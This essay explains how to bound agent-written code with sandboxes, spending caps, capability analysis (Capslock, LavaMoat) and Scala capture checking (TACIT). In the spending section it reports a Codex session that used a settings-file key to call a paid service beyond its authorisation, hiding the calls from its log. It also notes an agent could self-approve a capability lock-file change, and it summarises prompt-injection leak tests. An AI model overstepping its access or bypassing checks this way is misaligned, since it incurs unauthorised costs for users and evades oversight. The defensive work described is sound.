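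The other kind uses time slices, which Wasmtime calls epochs. The surrounding program advances a counter at regular intervals, and the running code repeatedly checks it against a deadline. This slows the code by about 10%, less than fuel does, but code that meets the deadline on a fast laptop may miss it on a slow one. With both kinds, the surrounding program can stop the code permanently, or pause it and decide later whether to continue. Neither kind can interrupt a function that the surrounding program supplies, so such a function needs its own timeout if it waits for a network reply.

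### Accepting only programs with a known bound

Linux takes the opposite approach with eBPF, which lets administrators load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. An endless loop there could hang the whole computer, so the kernel checks each program with a verifier before loading it. A program that passes can run at full speed, without time-consuming checks along the way.

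eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains the procedure. The verifier first maps the program's branches and rejects any code that can never run. It then simulates the program from the top and keeps track of the possible values of each variable. If a number lies between 10 and 30 and the program asks whether it exceeds 20, the verifier follows one path with 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. It accepts the program only if every path is safe and it can finish the whole simulation within a million instructions. That limit also guarantees that the verifier itself will stop.

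In exchange, programs can't contain endless loops or endless recursion, read arbitrary memory, use memory they haven't filled, or hold more than one lock at a time. Before 2019 the verifier rejected every loop. It now accepts a loop if it can simulate each round, so 100 rounds of 20 instructions with a few branches use up a few thousand of the million instructions. Branches can use up far more, because twenty independent yes-or-no choices produce over a million paths unless the verifier detects that some of them lead to the same state.

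The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) tested it on a loop that could never run, because no number could satisfy the conditions leading to it. The standard verifier simulated the loop anyway, and its 350,000 rounds of three instructions alone exceed the million-instruction limit. An improved version detected the contradiction after 10 instructions. The verifier has accepted unsafe programs too, according to several studies that Priya (2025) points to in *BeePL*.

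A developer can sometimes supply a proof of facts that the verifier couldn't work out. In the systems that *Keel* (2026) describes, the program comes with this proof, and the kernel only has to check it. The proof checker then becomes part of the trusted base. The Keel project found several bugs in an existing checker and wrote a replacement that it proved correct.

The invoice export can't run as an eBPF program because it needs to open files and build a spreadsheet. The company could still ask the agent for code with an obvious bound, such as one request per currency and at most three attempts at each, or at most 24 requests for eight currencies. But somebody would have to read the fetcher to confirm the limit. A meter outside the fetcher enforces the same limit without that review.

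### When consumption costs money

Limits on processor time and memory do little to control spending. A request to a paid service uses almost none of either on the computer that sends it, because the expensive work happens on other computers.

A developer described one such case from July 2026 on OpenAI's community forum, in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. The developer had told ten Codex sessions to keep analysing images and videos until each had finished its batch. One session wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service directly, using a key from the settings file of the developer's application. The scripts made 1,917 requests in one day, costing about $453. The account had a $600 monthly spending limit, but the bill for July came to $812.47. Codex's own request log contained none of these calls, because separate scripts had made them.

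The developer says the session did this after it reached the limit of a fixed-price subscription. In the quoted transcript lines, the limit message comes after the scripts, so the order of events is less certain than the charges, which come from a billing export. Nobody had authorised the spending. The developer's instructions hadn't mentioned the paid service, but the agent could read a working key.

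Claude Code has an option that stops an unattended run at a chosen dollar amount, according to *CLI Startup Flags Best Practice*. Keeping the key out of the session would have helped here, but this limit wouldn't have, because an agent's own budget doesn't include what a script spends with somebody else's key.

Small automatic payments can add up in the same way. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a Codex agent that repeatedly reviewed the same data while its owner was travelling. The account bought another $5 of credit whenever it ran low, sometimes more than 20 times a day, for a total of just under $500.

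A looping agent can also get more expensive with every step. Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and an agent typically sends the history of its work back to the model each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, ten steps send 110,000 tokens and a hundred steps send 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. In practice the cost grows more slowly, because providers charge less for repeated text and agents shorten their histories. Still, *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) reports a study in which agents' coding tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting about code, and most of the cost came from the text they sent.

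Cloud machines can cost even more. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes how someone gave an agent full access to an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and asked it to scan a hobbyist network. The agent started five machines with 48 virtual processors each, then repeatedly applied its setup, creating duplicates. A day later AWS charged the owner $6,531.30, though it eventually cut the bill to $1,894. People on the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

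### Why a spending cap can fail to stop spending

Many caps rely on billing data that arrives late, so an agent can exceed its cap by roughly its rate of spending multiplied by the delay. If the AWS bill built up evenly over 24 hours, the agent was spending about $272 an hour. It would have exceeded a cap by $45 with a ten-minute delay and by about $3,270 with a twelve-hour delay.

Both delays are realistic. Google's spending caps for its Gemini models take about ten minutes to act, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, and the customer pays for anything used in the meantime. AWS updates its budget information at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart.

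A cap may also leave some spending unlimited. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that each cap applies to one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. At the cap, Google pauses new use of that service but lets requests already under way finish. Machines and storage that are already running still cost money.

It is safer to limit which cloud machines the agent can start. The owner of the AWS account could have blocked large machines in advance and set an alert for each new machine. AWS records when a machine starts within minutes, long before the cost appears on a bill.

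The proxy that holds the key can enforce a strict spending cap on paid requests, because it acts before the company owes anything. Before forwarding a request, the proxy subtracts the request's maximum cost from the remaining budget, and refuses the request if too little is left. When the reply arrives, the proxy adds back whatever the request didn't use. If the proxy didn't reserve the money first, it could approve ten simultaneous requests against the same last dollar.

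### A budget for the invoice export

Suppose the company normally has 400 invoices a month in eight foreign currencies, and each exchange-rate request costs one cent. All the figures in this budget are invented:

| Resource | Expected use | Cap | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange-rate requests per month | 8 | 24 (3 times) | The proxy refuses more, and the fetcher reports an error |
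| Converter's running time | 20 seconds | 200 seconds (10 times) | The launcher kills the control group |
| Converter's memory | 150 MB | 600 MB (4 times) | The kernel kills the converter |
| Model cost of the agent's session | $10 | $30 (3 times) | The session pauses and a person decides |

The multiples differ because some mistakes do more harm than others. Three extra minutes of running time on a laptop hardly matter, so the time cap can be generous. The agent's session pauses because it is hard to predict how much it will use, and stopping it would waste the work so far.

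A tight cap can stop legitimate work. Suppose the company had capped the converter at 40 seconds, twice the expected time, and then had 1,300 invoices in December. At 20 invoices a second, the converter would need 65 seconds, so the launcher would kill it after 800 invoices. The 200-second cap is long enough for 4,000.

A loose cap may never take effect. If the company capped the exchange-rate service at $5,000 and the fetcher got stuck sending one request a second, it would spend $864 a day and take almost six days to reach the cap. The 24-request cap would stop it after 24 seconds, when it had spent 24 cents. Caps on a whole organisation are often this loose. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI coding project and took nearly five months to notice. Probably only a cap on that project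 would have caught the overspending.

A good cap is higher than the most that legitimate work needs and lower than the smallest loss the company would mind. The company can estimate what legitimate work needs by running the export on its busiest past month. If legitimate work could cost more than the company is willing to lose unnoticed, the company needs two limits. Work pauses at the lower limit until a person decides whether to continue, and nobody can exceed the higher limit without changing the budget.

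The proxy must also keep its count between runs. Otherwise, if the laptop restarted the failed fetcher every minute, each new run would get another 24 requests.

### Work that stops halfway

If the launcher kills the converter after 800 of 1,300 invoices, the spreadsheet may still look complete, and the bookkeeper could file a tax return from it. The converter should therefore write to a temporary file. The trusted program that checks the spreadsheet for formulas should give the file its final name only if the converter finished without an error. After a failure, the trusted program deletes the temporary file and leaves last month's spreadsheet untouched.

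Some effects last after the code stops. The company can't take back a paid request, so the fetcher should save each rate as it arrives and request only the missing ones on the next run. An agent that has started cloud machines needs a cleanup step that runs outside the agent, because killing the agent leaves the machines running. If a trusted program labels each machine with the session that started it, the cleanup step can delete that session's machines and no others. Before setting a hard cap on any task, the company should know how to undo the task's effects wherever the cap might stop it, or at least how to resume without repeating them.

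## Computing what ordinary code can reach

The invoice export's scope and budget apply to each program as a whole. They don't show which packages inside the converter open files, or whether last week's update to the spreadsheet package added an internet connection. A reviewer could find out by following references between objects if the code were written in a language such as Joe-E, but in an ordinary language any function can open a file or a connection, so somebody has to search the code for those that do.

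Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can automate that search. It produces a reach report, which lists the kinds of access a piece of code has and the calls that lead to each. In 2023 Google released Capslock, a tool that does this for Go programs. Other developers have since made a Java version and an experimental Rust version.

### How Capslock builds a report

Go programs normally use files, networks and other programs through the standard library, the functions that come with the language. Capslock therefore starts with a list of labels for those functions. Google explains that a package's label applies to every function in it that doesn't have its own label. For example, functions in the "os" package count as OPERATING_SYSTEM by default, but os.Chown, which changes a file's owner, counts as FILES.

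Next, Capslock builds a call graph, with an arrow from each function to every function it might call. Most calls name their target, but some depend on what a variable holds. For example, calling "Write" on a variable might write to a file or send data over a network. According to Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do*, the tool handles these calls with Variable Type Analysis, which traces which types of object could end up in each variable.

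Finally, Capslock starts from each function in the package being examined and follows the arrows until it reaches labelled functions. If the converter calls the spreadsheet package, which calls a compression package, which opens a file, the converter gets the label FILES. Capslock's report gives an example of such a chain and distinguishes direct calls from those that go through another package.

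| Category | What the code can do |
|---|---|
| FILES | Read or change files and folders |
| NETWORK | Connect to other computers or accept connections |
| READ_SYSTEM_STATE | Read environment variables and similar information |
| MODIFY_SYSTEM_STATE | Change environment variables or the working folder |
| OPERATING_SYSTEM | Use other functions in the "os" package |
| RUNTIME | Read or change Go's own settings, such as memory management |
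| EXEC | Start other programs |
| SYSTEM_CALLS | Send requests straight to the kernel |
| ARBITRARY_EXECUTION | Run assembly code or break Go's type rules |
| CGO | Run code written in C |
| UNSAFE_POINTER | Access memory without Go's usual checks |
| REFLECT | Inspect and create objects while running |
| UNANALYZED | Unknown, because Capslock couldn't follow a call |

Only the first six categories describe a resource. The other seven, from EXEC down, mark places where the code might do something that Capslock can't trace.

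Google's *Examples* applies the tool to a real attack. In August 2022 somebody copied thousands of GitHub repositories and added a malicious function to the copies. In Go packages, the function ran whenever the program started. It sent the computer's environment variables to an outside address and ran any commands that came back. Capslock's report on that function, slightly shortened, was:

```
EXEC                   1 call
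FILES                  1 call
MODIFY_SYSTEM_STATE    2 calls
NETWORK                1 call
OPERATING_SYSTEM       1 call
READ_SYSTEM_STATE      1 call
REFLECT                1 call
UNANALYZED             1 call
```

That is a lot of access for about 25 lines of code, and a reviewer who saw the list would probably read the function. (None of its lines opens a file, so the FILES entry presumably comes from inside a library function that it calls.)

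Reports on whole programs are much less informative, because ordinary programs also have long lists of capabilities. The Capslock project's example of a harmless program, which uses a database and the version-control system Git, has 11 of the 13 categories. Google also publishes Capslock results on deps.dev, a site about open-source packages. Its entry for *github.com/derailed/popeye* lists no direct calls that start other programs and 311 indirect ones. Four other categories have the same counts, so a few shared dependencies probably account for all of them. McClintock and Dethridge found that 9% of Go packages could start other programs through a dependency (*Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*).

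People can also misread the call chains. Google's walk-through of Capslock's report on itself attributes one entry to the protobuf library, but the chain printed just above that explanation doesn't include protobuf and ends in a function that stops a running process.

### From a report to a reach diff

A reviewer who can't judge 13 categories across 300 packages can still judge what changed in an update. A reach diff lists what the new version of the code can reach that the old version couldn't, and what it can no longer reach. McClintock and Dethridge found that fewer than 2% of updates to Go packages added a category, so a company that installs 100 updates a year might have to look at one or two.

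The simplest way to compute the diff is to store the accepted report in a file and compare each new report with it. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) describes a small tool, released by July 2026, that does this using Capslock's analysis. A developer runs "capcheck init" once and commits the resulting lock file to the repository. The project's automated tests then run capcheck on every pull request. If a package has gained a category, capcheck exits with an error, which the team can use to block the merge.

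Suppose the agent wrote the invoice export in Go, and the makers of its spreadsheet package release an update that checks online for newer versions. When the agent submits a pull request to install the update, capcheck might print:

```
capcheck: 1 new capability since baseline

  example.com/export/convert gained NETWORK
    convert/main.go:88:5    convert.saveSheet
                            example.com/sheets.Save
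                            example.com/sheets.checkForUpdate
                            net/http.Get
```

The converter's saveSheet function calls Save in the spreadsheet package. Save now calls checkForUpdate, which makes a web request. The reviewer can go straight to checkForUpdate and ask why saving a spreadsheet needs the internet. If the answer is good enough, somebody runs "capcheck update" and commits the new lock file. Otherwise, the company keeps the old version.

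With capcheck's default settings, however, this update would pass without any message. The default ignore list contains FILES, NETWORK, REFLECT and RUNTIME, because most projects would get too many messages about them. Ignoring NETWORK may suit a web server, which uses the network all the time, but the company should remove it from the list.

The diff also depends on how the agent divided the program into packages. By default, capcheck reports a category only when it is new to a package. If the fetcher and the converter were in the same package, that package would already have NETWORK, and the update would not change the lock file. The tool can compare individual functions instead, but the lock file then becomes much larger and changes more often.

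Another setting chooses the operating system, because Go can include different files in the program for each one. The default is Linux. If the bookkeeper's laptop runs Windows, the company needs a separate check for it, or the analysis will miss code that runs only on Windows.

An agent could get its own pull request to pass by running "capcheck update". The company should require a person to approve any change to the lock file or to capcheck's settings, as it would for a change to the scope.

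### What static analysis gets wrong

Some errors make the report list capabilities that the code never uses. Google's *Caveats* explains that Capslock assumes every block of code in a function might run. If a function opens a file only when its caller passes "true", every caller gets the label FILES, even those that always pass "false". Calls that depend on an object's type cause a similar problem. Suppose the spreadsheet package can write to anything that accepts data, and another part of the program gives it a network connection. Capslock may then report network access for the converter too, although the converter only ever gives the package a file.

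Other errors cause Capslock to miss access. A program that uses reflection can choose which function to call while it runs, for example by assembling the function's name from pieces of text. Capslock can't read C code, assembly code or other programs, and a program can also load extra code, called a plugin, after it starts. Capslock reports most of these features as separate categories, so the reviewer at least knows where the analysis stopped.

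Those warnings are most useful the first time they appear. Once the company has accepted REFLECT for the spreadsheet package, a later version can use reflection to hide a network call without adding a new category, so the diff will be empty.

Google also acknowledges that Capslock doesn't warn about possible data races. In a data race, two parts of a program use the same variable at the same time without coordinating, and at least one of them changes it. In Go, this can corrupt certain kinds of variable so badly that the program calls functions it was never written to call. An empty report is therefore not a proof, even for code that uses none of the features Capslock warns about.

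Analysis tools for other languages may give no warning even when code uses reflection. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) cites an earlier finding that OPAL, a tool that builds call graphs for Java, resolved only 6 of 16 reflection tests. In one small program, OPAL missed a call because the code stored a class's name in a variable instead of writing it out where it was used. OPAL did not warn that the graph was incomplete, so a security analyst might have concluded that the missing code could never run.

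The Rust version of Capslock can't follow calls from Rust into the C library that most programs use to contact the kernel, Harvey explains in *Measuring Least Privilege*. The developers therefore ran Rust's own tests, recorded which system calls each function made, and generated labels from the results. These labels don't yet distinguish a program that changes the state of the system from one that only checks whether it is printing to a terminal. Harvey expects people will have to review the labels before the tool is ready for production.

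Even a correct label leaves out most of what the company wants to know. NETWORK doesn't identify the host or the data, and FILES covers both reading an invoice and deleting the payroll. *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in a Rust package called rust-embed. The package was supposed to read files only from a folder the developer chose, but in debug mode it didn't check file paths properly and could read files elsewhere. Fixing the bug wouldn't have changed a report that uses Capslock's categories, because the package needs FILES either way.

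### How much the errors matter

The best measurement comes from *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025). The tool it describes monitors a Go program as it runs and traces each system call to the package responsible. It records what each package does during a trial run, then reports or stops anything new in later runs.

Cesarano and colleagues compared GoLeash with Capslock on five large Go projects, including Kubernetes, which companies use to manage containers. In one test, the malicious code collected information about the system and sent it to a remote server. They inserted it into one package at a time and counted it as detected if it needed a capability that the tool hadn't already attributed to that package. The totals across the five projects were:

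| Packages | Number | Capslock detected | GoLeash detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysed by both tools | 288 | 176 | 284 |
| Analysed only by GoLeash | 365 | – | 364 |
| Analysed only by Capslock | 1,056 | 725 | – |

Among packages that both tools could analyse, Capslock detected 61% of the insertions. It missed the others mainly because its categories are broad, so a package often already had the ones the malicious code needed. A further 365 packages ran during the test but were missing from Capslock's analysis, typically because the program reached them through reflection or plugins. If those count as misses, Capslock detected 27% of the insertions in code that ran.

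GoLeash's creators ran this comparison, and it probably makes their tool look better than it is. The trial run and the test used the same workload, so GoLeash had already observed all of the program's legitimate behavior. In real use, legitimate code that seldom runs could set off false alarms. GoLeash also can't observe packages that never run during the test, and Capslock detected 69% of the insertions in those packages. Cesarano and colleagues recommend using both kinds of tool.

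The 61% figure is the more relevant one for a reach diff, and it is too low to rely on. A diff will catch many careless attacks, and it takes few resources to run. But an attacker who knows that a package already has NETWORK and FILES can steal files without changing the report.

### Tools that enforce the list

When Google launched Capslock, it planned to let package maintainers declare the capabilities their code needs and run it in a sandbox that allows only those. Google's *capslock* (2025), which describes the December 2025 release, mentions only analysis. Capslock can therefore report that the spreadsheet package has gained network access, but it can't stop the package from using the network.

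LavaMoat, a tool for JavaScript, enforces limits on what each package can reach. It scans a program and writes a policy file listing which powerful functions each package uses and which other packages it may import. When the program runs, LavaMoat puts each package in a separate compartment that contains only what the policy allows. A policy can be fairly precise. For example, LavaMoat's *Using Policies* shows how to give a package fs.readFile, which reads files, without the functions that write or delete them. The package could still read any file that the program can.

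The scan grants whatever the code appears to use, so a package that was malicious from the start gets the access it needs to do harm. LavaMoat's *Reviewing Policy* therefore warns that the first generated policy provides no security until somebody reviews it. The scan may also grant more than a package needs. For example, a package that only reads environment variables may get the whole "process" object, which can also start other programs. Those programs run outside LavaMoat's control, so a reviewer should narrow the grant.

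If the analysis misses a call, LavaMoat's enforcement makes that call fail because it isn't in the policy. With only a report, the call would run unnoticed. The worst result of a missed call under enforcement is usually a broken program, which somebody will notice and investigate. If the scan reports access that the package never uses, the package gets a permission it doesn't need, which is harder to notice.

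*NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) tested this approach on 67 samples of known malicious JavaScript packages. The tool sorts access into seven categories and stops any package that uses one it wasn't granted. It could have stopped 66 of the attacks. For packages that were malicious from the start, this often depended on a developer refusing access that the tool's own scan had suggested granting. The one attack it couldn't have stopped was an update to node-ipc that needed only files and the network, which the previous, harmless version already used.

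Cornelissen and Balliu also ran NodeShield on 24 harmless programs. It correctly allowed 387 actions and wrongly flagged 18, all cases of one package importing another. The runs covered only about 15% of the programs' lines on average, so longer use would probably reveal more problems.

NodeShield shows a reviewer more access than it grants. If a package can't use the network itself but imports one that can, the reviewer sees network access for both, although only the imported package receives it. Miller and Shapiro described this as the difference between permission and authority. A reviewer needs to see the package's authority, but NodeShield can safely restrict the package to its own permissions.

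Cackle, a tool for Rust, enforces limits while developers build and test a program but doesn't restrict the finished program. It checks which kinds of function each package uses against a settings file, and ignores code that the finished program never calls. It can also run each package's build script in a sandbox with its own limits, which covers some of the installation and build steps that Capslock doesn't. Cackle's *cargo-acl 0.9.0* warns that code that runs during compilation might detect Cackle and produce something different, and tells users to assume "that circumvention is possible".

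### Using a report to decide what to read

A report can save reviewers a lot of reading even if it can't guarantee anything. Zoghbi and colleagues built Cargo Scan, which marks potentially dangerous operations in Rust code and guides a reviewer through them. They analysed the 10,000 most downloaded Rust packages and found that about 3% of the packages contained roughly 85% of these operations, while 3,434 packages contained none. They conclude that nobody needs to audit those 3,434. However, they examined each package without its dependencies, and a package with no such operations of its own can still call one that has them.

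They also audited hyper, a popular package for web connections. Hyper and its dependencies have 160,000 lines of code in 30 packages. Cargo Scan found that 17 of them contained operations hyper could reach. The auditors had to read an average of 13.1% of each package, counting every function that contained a marked operation. The median was 0.4%, because a few packages needed most of the reading.

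Reviewers sometimes had to read more than the marked function. In a separate audit of hyper and six of its dependencies, the safety of about 31% of the operations depended on how other code used them. For example, a function that opens any file it is given is safe only if its callers choose safe files. Cargo Scan lets the reviewer mark such a function and then lists every place that calls it. The tool doesn't yet compare versions of a package or examine build scripts.

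For the invoice export, the company should use both a reach diff and an enforced boundary. If the operating system gives the converter no network access, the spreadsheet package's update check will fail on the bookkeeper's laptop whether or not Capslock found it. The diff can still show the reviewer the new call before the merge, when it is easy to keep the old version. For the fetcher, which has to use the network, the boundary may be the only protection. If an update made the fetcher contact a different host, capcheck would report nothing, because the fetcher already has NETWORK. A rule that permits only the exchange-rate service would block the connection.

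## Using types to prove limits before code runs

Capslock has to infer what a Go function can reach because the function's declaration doesn't show whether it opens a file or contacts another computer. Some newer languages put that information in the declaration, and the compiler rejects any code that does more than its declaration allows.

A type describes what kind of value something is, and therefore what a program may do with it. For example, an invoice amount might have the type "Double", which means a number with decimals. The program can multiply it by an exchange rate, but the compiler will reject a line that treats it as a list of names. Functions have types too. A function that takes a client's name and returns the number of letters in it has the type "String -> Int", meaning it takes text and returns a whole number.

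In most languages, a function's type describes only its inputs and outputs. If the letter-counting function also emailed the name to a stranger, its type would be the same.

### Capture checking

Scala is a programming language that usually runs on the same software as Java. Its current version, Scala 3, has an experimental feature called capture checking, which adds to a value's type the capabilities that the value may hold. Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025), in *What's in the Box*, describe the notation, which gives the letter counter three possible types:

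```
String -> Int              uses no capabilities
String ->{console} Int     may use the console
String => Int              may use any capability
```

A function that uses no capabilities is called pure. The names in braces are an upper limit, so a function can use only those capabilities but doesn't have to use them all. If part of a program requires a pure function and somebody supplies a function that uses the console, the compiler stops with an error.

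When an object wraps a capability, the object's type still lists it. If a program builds a logger from a file and the console, the logger's type lists both, and any function that uses the logger counts as using both. Joe-E also requires code to hold a reference to a resource before using it, but a Joe-E function's type doesn't list the references the function holds.

The compiler works out most of these lists itself, so programmers seldom write them. Xu and colleagues converted Scala's standard collections library and had to change fewer than 5% of its roughly 30,000 lines.

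The lists are reliable only if code can't get around them, and ordinary Scala has several ways to do that. A type cast, for example, tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type, which may not mention the capability inside. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted form of the language that bans unchecked casts, reflection and other features that switch off the checks. Code in safe mode can call a library only if the library is also written in safe mode or a programmer has vouched for it. It can't print to the screen unless such a library provides a way. Mazur writes in *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* that the release introduced safe mode for code from agents and other untrusted code.

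### TACIT

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, a system that makes an agent act by writing Scala. To read a file or run a command, the agent sends TACIT a short snippet of code, which the compiler checks in safe mode. If the check fails, nothing runs and the agent gets the error message so it can try again. Otherwise, TACIT runs the snippet, which can reach files, networks and other programs only through TACIT's own library. The agent can be an existing product such as Claude Code.

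TACIT protects secrets with a wrapper called "Classified". When a snippet reads a file in a protected folder, it receives the text inside this wrapper. The snippet can't take the text out, but it can pass a pure function to the wrapper's "map" method, which applies the function to the text. The function can shorten, sort or count the text, but it can't save, send or print it, because each of those needs a capability. The method returns the result in a new wrapper.

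Here is a snippet that the compiler would accept, adapted to the invoice example:

```
requestFileSystem("/office") {
  val client = readClassified("/office/clients/0417.txt")
  val tidy = client.map(text => text.trim)
  println(tidy)
}
```

The code reads a client's file, removes the spaces at both ends of the text and prints the result. TACIT sends printed output to the user and the agent separately, so the user sees the text but the agent receives only "Classified(****)". The text therefore never reaches the company that runs the agent's model.

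The compiler would reject this version:

```
requestFileSystem("/office") {
  val client = readClassified("/office/clients/0417.txt")
  client.map(text => println(text))
}

Found:    (text: String) ->{x$1} Unit
Required: String -> Unit
```

The printing now happens inside the function given to "map", where the text is unwrapped. Printing needs a capability, which the compiler has named "x$1", and "map" accepts only functions without one. ("Unit" means that the function returns nothing useful.)

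Both snippets start by requesting access to a folder, and that access lasts only until the closing brace. The compiler rejects any attempt to keep it longer. For example, the block can't return a function that would open a file later, because that function's type would have to list a capability that doesn't exist outside the braces. In one recorded test run, an agent tried to return a list of open file entries from such a block, and the compiler rejected the code.

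The types enforce only part of this limit. A path is ordinary text that a snippet may assemble as it runs, so the library checks each path at run time and refuses any outside the folder. TACIT grants access to commands and network hosts in the same way, with a list of permitted names and a block of code in which the permission holds.

An agent that can't see a document can still get it summarised. TACIT can pass the wrapped text to a second model, which the user trusts and runs on their own machine, and the summary comes back wrapped. However, the function given to "map" is fixed once the agent writes it, so the function can't change its approach to suit the document's contents. *LACUNA*, by the same research group, removes that restriction by letting the local model write more code once it has the text. The compiler applies the same purity rule to that code.

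### What a person reviews instead

Odersky and colleagues expect a person to read the environment and the tool signatures rather than the snippets. The environment is a short definition of the resources the agent may use, and each signature lists what a tool takes and returns. In their example, an agent has to compare confidential contracts. Its environment contains a document database and an output file, and its tools are a function that compares two texts and another that queries a model.

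If the company wrote its invoice export in safe Scala, the part to review might begin like this:

```
object Environment {
  val invoices: InvoiceFolder = InvoiceFolder("/office/invoices")
  val output: ExportFile = ExportFile("/office/export.csv")
}

def convert(amount: Double, rates: RateTable): Double
```

Suppose reading from the invoice folder always gives a wrapped result, and only the export file accepts wrapped rows. The reviewer then has to decide whether these are the right folder and file, and whether any tool would let invoice data out some other way.

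The company previously had to split the export into two programs to keep invoice data away from the exchange-rate service. With wrapped invoices, one program can safely have access to both, because the code that sees an invoice has to be pure and so can't contact the service. As in the Joe-E design, the program has to download all the rates first. An operating-system sandbox around a single program couldn't keep the invoice data from the service, because it would have to let the program both read invoices and contact the service.

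A Scala method's signature doesn't list capabilities that the method gets from the object it belongs to. Scala requires that object to declare them in a "uses" clause. A reviewer who reads only the signatures could miss these capabilities, so the reviewer also has to check for the clause.

### What has to be trusted

The guarantee depends on the compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the compiled code and, if the user has one, the local model. It does not depend on the agent or the agent's model. Kern's safe coding at Google assumes well-meaning developers, but Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent may be working for an attacker.

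Xu and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that a simplified version of capture checking is sound, which is good evidence for the design. The proof was needed because earlier attempts to track capabilities inside lists and other collections had several soundness errors. It doesn't cover the compiler's code, and Odersky and colleagues say a further argument is needed to show that safe mode as a whole provides its promised guarantees.

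Mistakes are probably more likely in the library. Programmers can mark library code "@assumeSafe", which lets agents call it even though the compiler hasn't checked it in safe mode. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* explains that an agent can't put this mark on its own code, because it could then approve anything. But if a programmer marks a function that sends email and forgets to make it require a capability, the compiler will treat the function as pure, and code that handles classified text will be able to call it. Reviewers therefore need to read all code with this mark closely, even though they no longer do so for the agent's code.

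The local model must not retain the text it receives and repeat it in answer to a later question, but types cannot guarantee this. They also cannot guarantee that the protected list contains the right folders.

A program can reveal something about a secret by failing when the secret has a particular value. Failures such as division by zero are too common for the types to track, so TACIT catches them while the code runs and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any others.

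### The safety experiment

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of secrets, including confidential documents and passwords for online services. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, each ran the same 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. Every trial included an attempt to make the agent reveal a secret. In 120 of the 131, the agent also had a legitimate task, and the researchers checked whether it answered correctly.

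| Model | Secrets | Trials without a leak | Legitimate tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain text | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain text | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Claude leaked a secret in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11 when the secrets were plain text, but neither leaked any when the secrets were wrapped. Wrapping the secrets didn't make the agents less useful, although Claude's low usefulness score with plain text may be partly due to the set-up. It often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about a suspicious instruction instead of finishing the task.

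The numbers alone are weak evidence of safety, because a system that leaked once in every 50 trials would still have about a 7% chance of getting through 131 without a leak. The researchers also built the test around the property their types enforce, with every secret already in a protected folder, so they didn't test what happens to a password left in an ordinary file. The test does show that the software behaves as designed in these cases, and that agents can do useful work with text they can't see. The reason to expect the same result from other models and other attempts is the rule about pure functions, which doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

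On AgentDojo, a general benchmark that other researchers designed, TACIT did almost as well. Across 963 trials with each of two other models, the attacker's goal was met once. In that trial the agent did what the user asked, but it quoted a public hotel review, as the rules allowed, and the review contained the words the scoring program was checking for. LACUNA failed seven times with one of those models and once with the other, in slightly fewer trials. The LACUNA paper points out that types can't stop a misled agent from misusing access that its task needs.

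Protection affected usefulness unevenly in those tests. On office tasks with one model, TACIT completed 52.9%, while CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks secret data while a program runs, completed 81.4%. On travel tasks with the other model, TACIT completed 64.3% and CaMeL 1.4%, but Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' results as comparable.

### Can agents work this way?

In tests by Odersky and colleagues, agents did slightly better when they wrote typed programs with TACIT than when they called tools one at a time, as agents normally do. The tests simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and all three models improved in both settings, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers credit clearly structured results and the compiler's error messages. But the agents with TACIT could also combine several steps in one program, which may account for some or all of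 the gain.

MiniMax solved 41.7% of the 300 real programming problems in SWE-bench Lite with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems. The researchers suspect such work depends more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

The compiler rarely rejected the agents' code. In the customer-service tests, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and the setting, and most of those needed only one or two. Many of the errors were unrelated to capabilities. For example, agents often forgot that a dollar sign has a special meaning in some Scala strings. Checking a snippet took less than a second.

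LACUNA's results are less encouraging. On a wider version of the customer-service test, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is large, though the paper describes the results as "on par". In the shop setting, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's snippets. For a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 3.2% in the shop setting and 89% in a harder one about telephone service. LACUNA is harder for a model to use than TACIT because each snippet has to fit into a program that is already running. Stronger models would probably need fewer retries, but neither paper includes tests of the strongest ones on these tasks.

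### What the types leave open

Like other limits on reach, the types don't show that the code is correct. A rejected snippet gets another attempt, but one that compiles runs even if it's wrong.

Timing can also leak information. A pure function can't send a secret anywhere, but it can take longer for some secrets than for others, and code outside it could measure the difference. Odersky and colleagues exclude such channels from their guarantee. Each use of such a channel might reveal only one yes-or-no answer, which matters more for a short password than for a long contract. The types also don't limit a program's running time or memory use, so it still needs budgets and deadlines.

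External commands are the most serious gap for a coding agent. A program started by a snippet runs outside Scala's rules and can do whatever the operating system allows. Running a project's tests usually means starting such a program, and the agent may have written the tests. TACIT can restrict which commands an agent may start, but Odersky and colleagues still recommend adding a sandbox.

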